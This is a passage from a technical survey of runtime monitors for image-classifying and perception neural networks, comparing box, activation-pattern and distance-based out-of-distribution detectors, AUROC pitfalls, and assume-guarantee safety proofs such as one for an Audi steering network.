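A stored set assumes nothing about how neuron values are distributed and accepts every input used to build it. Statistical monitors can have both advantages too. Nearest-neighbour distance also makes no assumption about the distribution, and any score can accept the whole training set if the team sets the threshold at the highest training score, although one extreme example would then determine the threshold for all inputs.

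A more distinctive advantage is that engineers can use a box in safety proofs. Proving a property of a whole image network is usually infeasible because the input has so many pixels. In the method Cheng and colleagues describe, engineers assume only that the monitored layer's values lie inside the box, and prove that the remaining layers can't turn such values into an unsafe output. The monitor checks the assumption during operation.

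In the three-neuron network from the first section, training inputs of 0.5, 2 and 3 give a first-layer box with a between 0.5 and 3 and b equal to 0. Since c = max(0, a + 2b − 1), the output can't exceed 2 unless the monitor flags the input. The proof uses no information about x. Verification tools handle a box easily because its limits are linear. A threshold on Mahalanobis distance also defines a set of accepted values, but that set has a curved boundary.

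A score distinguishes slightly unusual activations from extremely unusual ones, and a team can adjust a single threshold to get the false alarm rate it wants. A box monitor has many limits and no obvious order in which to loosen them. Yahiaoui and colleagues solve this by counting the violated limits, which gives a single score. For on-off monitors, the Hamming distance to the nearest recorded pattern also gives a single score, in whole numbers.

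### Rankings that reverse with the kind of shift

*Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that tunes and compares monitors. Its library has 19 monitors, including boxes and the Gaussian intervals of Hashemi and colleagues, along with 9 datasets and 15 networks. The tool sorts unfamiliar inputs by kind, such as noise, changed lighting or new objects, and reports results for each kind separately because a single average would hide the differences.

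The table gives the AUROC of six monitors for a network trained on handwritten digits. GradNorm scores an input by the size of gradients similar to those the coverage method uses. KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters, and CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs.

| Unfamiliar images | GradNorm | Energy | Largest logit | Softmax | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
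| Digits with Gaussian noise | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Digits with more contrast | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Inverted digits | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Rotated digits | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| KMNIST | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

GradNorm is the best of all 19 monitors on noise and among the worst on inverted digits. Its AUROC of 0.00 on inverted digits means that it scored practically every one of them as more familiar than practically every ordinary digit. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

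Some of the other low figures look like artefacts. The energy and largest-logit columns add up to 1.00 in every row, although the two scores are nearly the same quantity and should agree. Most likely, the software reversed one of them, treating high values as familiar for one monitor and unfamiliar for the other. The nearest-neighbour column probably has the same fault, and reversing it gives 1.00 for inverted digits and 0.98 for CIFAR-10. The Gaussian monitor also has an AUROC of 0.00 on inverted digits, yet a tuned version flagged all of them.

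The reversal within GradNorm's column doesn't depend on this. If the direction of its score were flipped, GradNorm would get 1.00 on inverted digits and 0.11 on noise, so one of the two results is very poor either way.

Even a perfect score can depend on the hardware. When Azeem and colleagues ran the same test on a CPU instead of a GPU, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance fell from 1.00 to 0.12 on inverted digits and from 0.98 to 0.53 on KMNIST. They traced the drops to rounding differences of about one in a million, which a standard routine for computing the covariance matrix had greatly amplified.

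Box monitors are missing from the AUROC comparison because they have no single threshold to vary. Azeem and colleagues tested them separately. They tuned four monitors by random search to detect CIFAR-10 photographs while accepting at least 70% of ordinary digits. The table gives the share of images that each monitor flagged:

| Images | Boxes | Energy | Gaussian intervals | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
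| Ordinary digits (false alarms) | 9% | 3% | 29% | 17% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 17% | 99% | 2% |
| Inverted digits | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| KMNIST | 1% | 31% | 91% | 15% |
| Digits with Gaussian noise | 9% | 8% | 29% | 19% |

The boxes flagged 9% of the digits and none of the photographs, which is worse than raising alarms at random, even though they had been tuned on such photographs. Henzinger and colleagues reported better results. The failure may be due more to the random search than to the boxes. When tuned on KMNIST, the boxes did better than the other three on noisy and altered digits, except inverted ones.

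The Gaussian monitor looks much better, but it also raised about nine times as many false alarms as the energy monitor. A fair comparison would have to set both monitors to the same false alarm rate.

### OpenOOD and the comparison that is missing

Researchers usually compare such detectors using OpenOOD, which supplies trained networks, fixed sets of familiar and unfamiliar images, and implementations of many detectors. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses all four of its datasets of familiar images and adds newer networks. *OpenHAIV* (2025) describes an extension, OpenOOD-VLM, for models that process images and text together.

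The 21 detectors that Liu and colleagues took from OpenOOD include no box monitor and no pattern monitor. Yahiaoui and colleagues have since run their graded boxes on the same benchmark. The two papers report the same figures for plain softmax confidence to three decimal places, so they almost certainly used the same networks and images, and it is reasonable to put their AUROC results side by side:

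| Detector | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, far | CIFAR-10, near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.907 | 0.778 | 0.880 |
| Energy | 0.912 | 0.798 | 0.876 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.897 | 0.694 | 0.842 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.930 | 0.824 | 0.906 |
| Neuron activation coverage | 0.946 | 0.870 | 0.909 |
| Graded boxes, weighted | 0.945 | 0.887 | 0.907 |

Graded boxes perform about as well as the best scores in this comparison. On images that resemble the training data, nearest neighbours, coverage and boxes perform nearly the same. These boxes use several layers and take the softmax probabilities as weights, so the result doesn't apply to the yes-or-no boxes of 2019.

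No published comparison seems to test the 2018 pattern monitor, boxes and current distance scores together on OpenOOD. The Monitizer library doesn't include the pattern monitor either. The nearest substitute is the pooled version by Olber and colleagues, which they tested on their own combinations of datasets.

### How the test images decide the winner

Results for a single kind of unfamiliar image can be almost meaningless. In the tables of Liu and colleagues, one detector combines Mahalanobis distances from several layers. For the CIFAR-10 network, its AUROC is 0.992 when the unfamiliar images are handwritten digits, the best of all the methods, but only 0.525 when they are scenes from Places365. Grey digits differ from colour photographs in their most basic statistics, and early layers respond to those. The result for scenes suggests that the detector can't recognise an unfamiliar object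 in an ordinary photograph.

Cheng and colleagues cite their own tutorial as an example of how not to collect test data, because it used images of clothes as the only unfamiliar inputs for a digit classifier.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) tests 21 post-hoc detectors on a harder set of unfamiliar images, taken from ImageNet's own validation set. At a 5% false alarm rate, every combination of detector and network missed at least 64.4% of them. Even with the best detector for each test, the network that did best on other test sets missed an average of 21.2% on those sets and 65.0% on this one. Detectors based on Mahalanobis distance were the best, or within 2.3 percentage points of the best, for every network, while those that reshape activations or weights were the weakest group. Yet ASH, which reshapes activations, did best in two of the six ImageNet comparisons above.

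Mislabelled test images, by contrast, make monitors look worse than they are. Azeem and colleagues give the example of a traffic sign that shows a truck, from a dataset that researchers might use as unfamiliar data for a CIFAR-10 network. CIFAR-10 has a truck class, so a network that classifies the image as a truck is right, and the monitor shouldn't be penalised for not flagging it. OpenOOD removes 1,305 images from Places365 because of such overlaps.

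When test images are altered artificially, the result depends on how strong the alteration is. In the tuned comparison above, boxes and Gaussian intervals flagged noisy digits at the same rates as clean ones. They may have failed to detect the noise, or the noise may have been too mild to need flagging. Azeem and colleagues point out that a distortion must be strong enough to make a familiar image unfamiliar, and there is no agreed way to decide when it is.

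Researchers in other fields share this concern. *MOOD* (2026) compares 17 detectors in 264 settings on materials data and, according to its documentation, should be used as one benchmark among several.

### Why a high AUROC can hide poor detection

AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, including many that no team would use. Suppose one detector scores 10% of familiar inputs above every unfamiliar one and the other 90% below every unfamiliar one. Its AUROC is 0.90. A second detector scores 80% of unfamiliar inputs above every familiar one and scores the rest no differently from familiar inputs. Its AUROC is also 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.90. At a threshold that allows 1% false alarms, the first detector catches no unfamiliar inputs, while the second catches about 80% of them.

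An AUROC of A does not guarantee that a detector will catch any unfamiliar inputs at false alarm rates below 1 − A. For example, a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 could miss every unfamiliar input at a false alarm rate of 0.9%.

Real detectors show milder versions of this. In the near test for CIFAR-10, energy and the older method OpenMax both have an AUROC of 0.876, but at a 5% false alarm rate, energy misses 61% of the unfamiliar images and OpenMax misses 44%. The entropy check that Sateesan and Dushku tested is a more extreme case, with an AUROC of 0.836 but a detection rate of 2.8% at 1% false alarms.

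Results at a 5% false alarm rate are more informative than AUROC, but that rate is still too high for continuous use. For a car camera that processes ten images a second, one false alarm an hour means one in 36,000 familiar images. OpenOOD's CIFAR tests contain 9,000 familiar images, too few to set a threshold for that rate, let alone to measure how much the detector still catches at it.

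## What an alarm proves and what silence proves

AUROC and false alarm rates describe how a monitor behaves over many inputs, but some conclusions about a single input follow from logic alone. If a pattern monitor raises an alarm, no input in the record for the predicted class produced a pattern within the radius of the new one. If one had, the enlarged record would contain the new pattern and the monitor would have accepted it. For a monitor with one box per class, an alarm proves that at least one neuron's value was higher or lower than every value recorded for that neuron in the predicted class.

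### How far "always genuine" reaches

Cheng and colleagues argue that any unseen pattern their 2018 monitor reports is "always genuine", a "sure guarantee" that they say statistical methods can't match. They expect this guarantee to help with certification, because the images a car meets on the road are likely to differ from the test set, which undermines any claim about probabilities.

An alarm proves that the input's activation pattern was unseen in training, but many useless monitors could provide a similar guarantee. A monitor that stored the exact pixels of every training image and flagged everything else would flag only unseen images, but it would flag almost every picture a camera takes. A nearest-neighbour detector also provides a similar guarantee, since a distance above the threshold proves that no stored vector lies within that threshold of the input.

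The record also leaves out the roughly 400 training images that the digit network misclassified. If one of those images appeared in operation, the network would repeat its mistake, and the monitor could raise an alarm about an image from the training set. The paper's abstract therefore overstates what an alarm proves when it describes one as a warning that the decision "is not based on the training data".

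Cheng states the guarantee more carefully in the 2020 paper on robust monitors. An alarm implies that no training input is close to the new one on the monitored features. Two inputs can be close in the ordinary sense yet have different patterns, as 1.05 and 0.98 do in the three-neuron network. An alarm from a robust monitor does give information about the inputs themselves.

An alarm does not prove that the network's answer is wrong. At radius 2, the digit network classified two out of three flagged images correctly. Cheng and colleagues also use the measured error rate among flagged images as evidence that an alarm may mean a mistake, but that argument assumes the data have not shifted. The monitor's guarantee was meant to avoid that assumption, and it holds even if the data shift, but it covers only activation patterns, not whether the answer is correct.

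### When an alarm would prove a mistake

Henzinger and colleagues state two propositions about their boxes. First, the monitor by construction always accepts an input used to build it. Second, if the record has "converged", meaning that no further input of a known class would enlarge it, an alarm proves that the input does not belong to the class the network predicted.

Suppose the network correctly labels an image as a 3. Adding the image to a converged record would not change the record, so the image's activation vector must already lie in one of the boxes for 3, and the monitor accepts it. Therefore, if the monitor rejects an image that the network labelled as a 3, the image can't be a 3.

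This is a much stronger result than the 2018 guarantee, but no amount of testing can establish that a record has converged. If a team checks 10,000 new familiar inputs and finds them all inside the boxes, the share of familiar inputs outside could still be as high as 0.03%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a camera that takes ten frames a second would cause about 11 false alarms an hour.

Boxes may also keep growing for a very long time. By the ranking argument in the section on false alarms, after n recorded inputs, a new input falls outside a neuron's recorded range with probability 2/(n + 1). As the record doubles from n to 2n, these probabilities add up to about 2 ln 2, or 1.4 new extremes per neuron, however large n is. The limits of a box over 40 neurons should therefore move about 55 times in total, whether the record grows from 6,000 to 12,000 inputs or from 6 million to 12 million.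 If every neuron's lower limit is already zero, as can happen after a ReLU, only the upper limits can move, and they should do so about 28 times.

The calculation assumes that no two inputs give the same value. A computer can represent only a finite number of images, so growth must eventually end, but that could take more images than anyone will ever collect. On-off patterns are more likely to converge because there are far fewer of them. Even then, a long run without a new pattern is only statistical evidence that none is left.

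A team could instead enlarge the boxes to try to cover all familiar inputs. Henzinger and colleagues found that an enlargement factor of 0.09 removed every false alarm in a test with five known digits. But they determined that factor from the same test images, so the result doesn't show that every future image of those digits will fit inside the boxes.

The definition of convergence also covers every input of a known class, however unusual, including a stop sign covered in snow. If the record has converged only for signs in clear weather, an alarm on a snowy sign doesn't prove that the network misclassified it. The second proposition would apply there only if the record already covered every snowy stop sign the network can recognise. The proposition is therefore hardest to apply in unfamiliar conditions, which are the reason for having a monitor.

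### The same linear region with different answers

Silence proves less than an alarm does, because a vector inside a box may come from an input of another class. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest running a second kind of detector in parallel.

Even when an input's activation pattern matches one from training across the whole network, the network can still mislabel the input. Suppose the three-neuron network answers B if its output y is above 1.5 and A otherwise, while the correct label is B for inputs between 2.8 and 5 and A for all others. A team has tested the network on 2 and 3 and found both answers correct.

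| Input | Pattern | Output, x − 1 | Network's label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (tested) | 101 | 1 | A | A |
| 3 (tested) | 101 | 2 | B | B |
| 2.6 | 101 | 1.6 | B | A |
| 7 | 101 | 6 | B | A |

All four inputs lie in the same linear region, so the network applies the same formula to each. An exact-match monitor built from the two tested inputs would accept the other two, even though the network gets both wrong. It gets 2.6 wrong because its boundary between the labels is slightly off. It gets 7 wrong because it uses the same formula on both sides of a point where the correct answer changes.

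A shared region guarantees that the difference between two inputs' outputs is exactly T times the difference between the inputs, where T is the region's matrix (here 1). Each region is convex, meaning that it contains every point on a straight line between two of its points. If two inputs in a region get the same label, so does every input on the line between them, because the scores change linearly along it. The pattern holds no information about whether that label is correct, which depends on the task.

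A match in a single layer guarantees less, since inputs with the same pattern there may have gone through different linear functions in earlier layers. If the monitored layer is the last one before the output, the output layer applies the same weights to every input, and the pattern shows only which terms of the sum are zero. For example, if the layer has two neurons whose values are the scores for classes A and B, the vectors (5, 1) and (1, 5) share the pattern 11, but the first is labeled A and the second B.

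### Combinations that nobody recorded

A monitor with a radius accepts some patterns that no training input produced. With 40 neurons and a radius of 2, it accepts up to 820 extra patterns for each recorded one. When it is silent, at least one recorded pattern is within two bits of the new one. A box monitor's silence doesn't prove that the new activations are close to those of any single training input, because the limits for different neurons can come from different training inputs.

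In *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2022) looked for the emptiest parts of a box. They define a corner as a region where every neuron is close to its lower or upper limit, so a box over d neurons has 2^d corners, or about 1.1 trillion for 40 neurons. The 60,000 training images of digits can occupy at most one in 18 million of these corners, but the monitor accepts vectors in all of them.

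To find corners far from the training data, they turn each neuron's value into a three-bit code. 000 means close to the lower limit, 111 means close to the upper limit, and 001 and 011 are the two intervals in between. The Hamming distance between two of these codes is the number of intervals they are apart, which isn't true of the two-bit code described earlier. They store the codes in a decision diagram, subtract the occupied corners from the set of all corners, and remove those within a chosen distance of a training example. In their two-neuron illustration, they drop the empty corner 111000 because it is only one bit from a training example at 011000, and keep 000111 because its nearest example is two bits away.

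They then drew ten activation vectors from each of 1,000 empty corners of a digit monitor and fed them to the rest of the network. The network gave many of these vectors a high softmax probability for some digit, even though it had no training data in those corners. They retrained only the layers after the monitored one to give each digit a probability of about 10% for such vectors. Test accuracy barely changed, from 98.8% to 98.84%, and the boxes remained valid because the earlier layers stayed the same.

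This experiment shows what the network would do with such vectors, but some corners may not be reachable from any real image. Cheng and colleagues note that only formal verification could determine whether a given corner is reachable. Someone can also get an unsuitable input past a monitor by deliberately making it produce an activation pattern seen in training.

### Proofs that hold while the monitor is silent

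Silence proves much more when engineers have already checked the whole box. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) applies this approach to a network from the carmaker Audi. The network reads a camera image and computes the next point for the car to steer towards. It was designed as a backup for a conventional system that detects objects and lane markings.

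Let v = (v₁, …, v_d) be a vector of values for the d neurons in the monitored layer, with recorded limits m_i and M_i for neuron i. Let g be the calculation that the remaining layers perform, and let R be the set of unsafe outputs. A solver searches for a vector v that satisfies

m₁ ≤ v₁ ≤ M₁, …, m_d ≤ v_d ≤ M_d, and g(v) ∈ R.

The first conditions keep v inside the box, and the last one requires the output to be unsafe. If the solver proves that no v meets all of these conditions, no input whose activations lie in the box can produce an unsafe output. This is called assume-guarantee reasoning. The monitor checks the assumption for each input.

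In the box from the previous section (a between 0.5 and 3, b equal to 0), the three-neuron network's output is at most 2. If the unsafe outputs are those above 2.5, this bound proves that no point in the box produces an unsafe output.

| Input | a, b | Monitor | Output | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.5, 0 | silent | 1.5 | proved safe |
| 3.2 | 3.2, 0 | alarm | 2.2 | safe, but outside the proof |
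| −1 | 0, 1 | alarm | 1 | safe, but outside the proof |
| 7 | 7, 0 | alarm | 6 | unsafe |

An alarm here means that the proof doesn't apply to the input, though the output may still be safe, as it is for 3.2 and −1. If there is no alarm, the proof applies even to a strange input, because it covers every vector in the box. The box's empty corners don't invalidate the proof, since the solver has to check them too.

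However, a single unsafe vector in an empty corner makes the proof fail, even if no real image would produce it. Cheng and colleagues found that boxes were often too large for a useful proof, so in some cases they also recorded the range of the difference between neighbouring neurons. This cuts off some corners with less computation than the octagons described earlier.

A proof of safety for every possible image would have made the monitor unnecessary, but attempts to find one always turned up counterexamples that looked nothing like a road, such as images without texture. A box built from training data excludes many of these. The data came from a stretch of the A9 motorway in Germany and covered different weather conditions and lanes.

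### The assumption the monitor doesn't check

In the three-neuron example, the same outputs are unsafe for every input. Audi's network also needed a condition on the image, because steering far left is unsafe on a road that bends right but not on one that bends left. Nobody can write "the road bends to the right" as a formula over pixels, so Cheng and colleagues trained a small extra classifier, h, to recognise the bend from the activations in a late layer, and added the condition h(v) = 1 to the search.

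With this method, they proved the network would never suggest steering far to the left when the road bends to the right, as long as the monitor's assumption holds. They could not prove it would never suggest going straight ahead there, and suspected the cause was the network itself. For other conditions, such as traffic in the neighbouring lanes, the extra classifier did little better than chance. The late layers had probably discarded that information because choosing a steering point didn't require it.

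The proof also assumes that h is always right. If h misses a bend to the right, the solver has not checked that case, and the network could suggest steering far to the left while the monitor stays silent. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that with an imperfect h, the guarantee becomes statistical. A team then has to estimate how often h misses a bend, and that estimate can be wrong when the data shift.

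### Repairing a proof after an alarm

Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, used alarms to find where a proof had to be extended. The network in their one-tenth-scale car took a 224 × 224 pixel image and predicted the horizontal position of the next waypoint. The proof covered only the layers after the convolutions, largely because verification tools could not handle the whole network. As the car drove around a track, the monitor recorded any values outside the box. Cheng and Yan then enlarged the box to include them and checked whether the safety property still held.

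They could reuse most of the original proof, which stores a set of possible values for each layer. If the vectors in the enlarged box still fall inside the stored set a layer or two later, the rest of the proof remains valid. In one small example, widening the inputs raised the estimated maximum of a neuron from 12 to 12.4, above the proof's limit of 12. An exact calculation gave a maximum of 6.2, so the limit still held.

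In four trials on the car's networks, the repeat check took 0.16% to 5.27% of the original time, and the property held each time. These alarms had invalidated the original proof without revealing any unsafe behaviour. When Cheng and Yan also adjusted the network's weights, the check took 4.19% to 37.52% of the original time.

A system may depend on several assumptions. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) write the conditions for a safety proof as a logical formula and combine the monitors' results into a level of confidence in the guarantee. For example, if a proof needs two assumptions and each has a 95% chance of holding, the chance that both hold is at least 90%, whether or not they are independent.

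On-off patterns can also serve as the condition of a proof. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) observe that proofs about classifiers usually cover a neighbourhood around one reference input, and they find these neighbourhoods too small to include the test inputs. They propose using activation patterns instead, and *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) does the same. If a verifier proves that every input with a certain pattern gets the label "stop sign", a matching input is certain to get that label, though the picture may not show a stop sign.

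### Why a measured accuracy has no such boundary

A proof covers every vector in the box and none outside it. A measured accuracy is an average over a set of inputs and doesn't define a region where it holds. The digit network's 98.81% accuracy already includes the 7.66% of validation images that the monitor flags at radius 0, so an alarm can't show that an image falls outside that result.

A team could create a boundary by measuring accuracy only on images that the monitor accepts. An alarm would then mean that the accuracy figure doesn't apply to the new image. Silence still wouldn't guarantee the figure, because the figure, unlike a safety proof for the same box, depends on the mixture of accepted images. Suppose 99% of them are easy, with an error rate of 1%, and the rest are hard, with an error rate of 50%. The average error rate is about 1.5%. If the proportions reverse after deployment,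 it rises to almost 50% without an alarm.

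## Whether flagged inputs are the ones the network gets wrong

A network can still give the right answer on an input with an unseen activation pattern, so only counting errors can show whether unseen patterns and wrong answers are linked. A monitor meant to protect a result measured on a test set must meet two conditions. The error rate must differ between flagged and unflagged inputs, because otherwise the measured accuracy applies equally well to both. The unflagged inputs must also contain few errors, because otherwise removing the flagged ones hardly changes the result.

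The network misclassified 32% of the images that the 2018 digit monitor flagged at radius 2, and 1.0% of the others. The monitor flagged only 60 images, so the 32% is uncertain, but even the lower end of a 95% confidence interval is about 21%.

The monitor left 100 of the network's 119 errors unflagged. Discarding all 60 flagged images would raise the network's accuracy from 98.81% to 98.99%. Discarding 60 images that the network got wrong would raise it to 99.41%.

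### Ranking inputs by how close the training data come

A yes-or-no check on exact patterns can't do much better in a large network, because almost every input is new. Ji and colleagues ran into this when they tried to give each linear region its own error rate. The obvious method is to count the network's mistakes on the N_i training inputs in region i and add a margin for chance:

error in region i ≤ observed error + √(ln(2/δ) / (2N_i))

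The bound holds with probability above 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, a region needs at least 185 training inputs for the margin to fall below 0.1. With one training input the margin is 1.36, larger than any possible error rate, and with none it is infinite. Nearly all test inputs fall in regions with no training inputs, so they get the same infinite bound and can't be ranked by it.

Ji and colleagues therefore let every training input count toward every region, with a weight that falls as the Hamming distance d between the two patterns grows:

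k = e^(−d²/(2ρ²))

With ρ = 16, the value they chose most often for ResNet-50, a training input with an identical pattern has a weight of 1. One that differs in 16 bits has a weight of 0.61, one that differs in 32 bits has 0.14, and one that differs in 64 bits has 0.0003. Adding up the weights, and scaling them so that the total over all patterns is 1, gives the density P around a pattern. The new bound is

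smoothed error + (1/P) · √(ln(2/δ) / (2N)),

where N is the size of the whole training set and the smoothed error gives more weight to mistakes on training inputs with similar patterns. The fewer training inputs there are near a pattern, the smaller P is and the higher the bound.

This bound doesn't give a usable error rate. P is spread over every possible bit string, so it is tiny. For a layer of only 40 neurons, with ρ = 16, δ = 0.001 and the 42,500 training images that Ji and colleagues used, the second term is at least 5 billion. They use the logarithm of the bound, and only to rank inputs.

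At that size, the second term is also much larger than the smoothed error, so the order depends almost entirely on density. The score is then a graded version of the Hamming check, and the experiments fairly test whether novelty predicts mistakes.

Ji and colleagues used only the last ReLU layer in their experiments, because working with the patterns of a whole deep network is intractable. They chose ρ and δ by how well the score separated correct predictions from incorrect ones on 7,500 validation images. The method therefore needs labelled familiar images but no unfamiliar ones.

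The table compares the monitor with the entropy of the softmax output, a measure of the network's uncertainty, using AUROC averaged over five training runs. SVHN is a dataset of house-number photographs.

| Network and training images | Inputs to detect | Density | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.858 | 0.853 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.886 | 0.869 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | misclassified test images | 0.907 | 0.914 |
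| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.862 | 0.822 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.915 | 0.858 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | misclassified test images | 0.889 | 0.890 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.738 | 0.725 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.797 | 0.786 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | misclassified test images | 0.864 | 0.856 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.750 | 0.745 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.807 | 0.814 |
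| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | misclassified test images | 0.827 | 0.859 |

Density is better than entropy at detecting unfamiliar images in seven of eight comparisons, by 0.018 on average over all eight. For misclassified images, entropy is better in three of four comparisons, though once by only 0.001. The paper's summary table makes density look slightly better at detecting misclassified images than it is, because its averages match the CIFAR-10 networks alone and leave out density's large deficit on ResNet-50 with CIFAR-100.

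Still, an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.91 is strong evidence that familiar images with few close neighbours among the training patterns are more often wrong. Ji and colleagues also measured how accurate the networks become if a team discards the images with the worst scores. Their figure is an average over all possible cutoffs, from keeping every image to keeping almost none. The last column, which is not in the paper, gives the result for a ranking that puts every error below every correct answer:

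| Network and training images | All images | Density | Entropy | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 92.0% | 98.8% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 90.8% | 98.3% | 98.4% | 99.6% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 70.4% | 90.4% | 89.5% | 95.1% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 72.9% | 90.2% | 91.6% | 95.9% |

The gain of 20 percentage points for VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 is about four fifths of the largest possible gain. But this gain is an average over all cutoffs, which corresponds to discarding about half of the images, and few applications could tolerate that.

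Entropy does about as well as density here and takes almost no computation, but density also works for networks that don't output probabilities, such as one that predicts a steering point.

Density also tracks how familiar an image looks more closely than entropy does. Ji and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-100 classes by their scores on a CIFAR-10 network and checked whether the mammals and vehicles, which resemble the training classes, scored as more reliable. The correlation was 0.51 for density and 0.25 for entropy. This didn't make density better at finding errors, and it can make it worse. The network has no correct label for most of these animals and vehicles, but the more they look like the training classes, the less likely density is to flag them.

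### Patterns that few images share

In *Investigating the Compositional Structure Of Deep Neural Networks*, Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues (2020) grouped images by shared patterns and looked at which groups contained the errors. They trained three small networks on MNIST, each with five hidden layers, to accuracies of 95.8% to 98.3%. Their algorithm first clusters images that have the same pattern in the last hidden layer. If the network gives different labels to images in a cluster, the algorithm tries to split the cluster by the patterns in the previous layer, and continues backwards until the labels agree or splitting no longer helps.

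The clusters averaged three to five images, and the largest held up to 2,000. Most misclassified images were alone in their clusters, while correctly classified ones were typically in much larger clusters. Small clusters also contained more of the images that the network had learned during training and then got wrong again.

Huchette and colleagues summarize the work by Craighero and colleagues as finding that inputs from smaller linear regions are often misclassified. A region is "smaller" here if few images share its activation pattern. Craighero and colleagues didn't measure the regions' geometric size.

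The algorithm splits only clusters with mixed labels, which contain images near the network's boundary between two classes, where mistakes are common. Some misclassified images may therefore be alone in their clusters because of this splitting rule rather than because their last-layer pattern was rare.

Being alone in a cluster also doesn't mean that an image is probably misclassified. In the most accurate network, clusters held about four images on average, or about 25 clusters per 100 images. If half of those clusters held a single image, 12 or 13 of every 100 images would be alone. The network misclassifies fewer than 2 in 100, so at least six out of seven of the lone images would be classified correctly.

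### Unfamiliar inputs as a stand-in for errors

In many studies, researchers measure how well a monitor separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, without counting the network's errors. They assume that this shows how well the monitor separates wrong answers from right ones. Guérin and colleagues object to that assumption. They argue that researchers should judge a monitor by whether it detects inputs outside the network's scope, which they define as the set of inputs the network answers correctly.

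In their test with images of new classes, described in the first section, a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs usually missed more than 7% of the network's errors. That figure depends on how common unfamiliar images are. Suppose a network gets 6.3% of familiar images wrong, like the one in their brightness example. If half of all images belong to new classes, the network makes 6.3 errors on familiar images for every 100 on new ones, and the perfect detector misses 5.9% of all errors. If only one image in a hundred belongs to a new class, the detector misses 86%, because most errors are then on familiar images.

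Which monitor looks best also depends on the goal. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors across 54 combinations of networks and unfamiliar images. The box monitor of Henzinger and colleagues clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it didn't stand out in the same way at detecting unfamiliar images. A team that picked a monitor by its score on unfamiliar images could easily pick a worse one for finding errors.

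The 2018 monitor leaves misclassified training images out of its record, and a comparison by Guérin and colleagues supports this rule. They built single boxes with and without misclassified training images. Leaving them out raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, and the share of alarms that were errors stayed at 68%. The effect is small, but their CIFAR-10 network had misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images.

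Li and colleagues argue that the same detectors also aren't good at recognising unfamiliar inputs. Using four networks trained on ImageNet, they trained a linear classifier to separate the features of familiar images from those of unfamiliar ones. This gave the classifier examples of exactly the images it had to detect, which no real monitor would have, but it still couldn't fully separate the harder sets.

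Some inputs overlap too much in these features for any monitor to separate them, as with the dogs and cats in the first section. But Li and colleagues go a little too far when they treat the classifier's remaining errors as a limit on every method that uses these features, since a curved boundary can sometimes separate points that a linear one can't.

They also found that many features hinder detection. Keeping only the directions that best separated one set of unfamiliar images raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. The choice didn't transfer, however. With one of the transformers, the directions that helped most with new object classes worsened detection of textures and of plants and animals. A team selecting neurons for a pattern monitor probably faces the same difficulty, because the most useful neurons depend on the kind of unfamiliar input,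 which the team doesn't know in advance.

There are reasonable replies to the argument that only errors matter. One is that every alarm on an image from a new class flags an error, since a network can't be right about a class it doesn't have. Guérin and colleagues accept this.

Another reply is that an evaluator may want to know where a measurement or a conditional proof stops applying, whether or not the network answers correctly there. Dario and colleagues take a middle position. They want activation monitors scored on errors, along with separate checks on the input itself. They argue that seriously abnormal images are rare, so it is acceptable for a system to reject most of them even if the network would have handled them correctly.

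### The landing study

Dario and colleagues tested this arrangement in the runway study described in the first section. An error here means a missed runway, a false one, or one located too imprecisely. They give the share of images that each monitor rejected rightly and wrongly, and from those shares it is possible to work out the error rates on both sides of each alarm:

| Monitor | Images flagged | Error rate among flagged | Error rate among the rest | Errors missed |
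|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft position and attitude | 20.5% | 22% | 20% | 77% |
| Image statistics | 19.1% | 21% | 20% | 80% |
| Activation boxes | 10.6% | 38% | 18% | 80% |
| All three | 40.8% | 24% | 18% | 52% |

The checks on position and image statistics test directly for unusual conditions, but the images they flagged were barely more likely to contain an error than other images. The activation boxes flagged images with a much higher error rate but, like the 2018 digit monitor, missed most of the errors.

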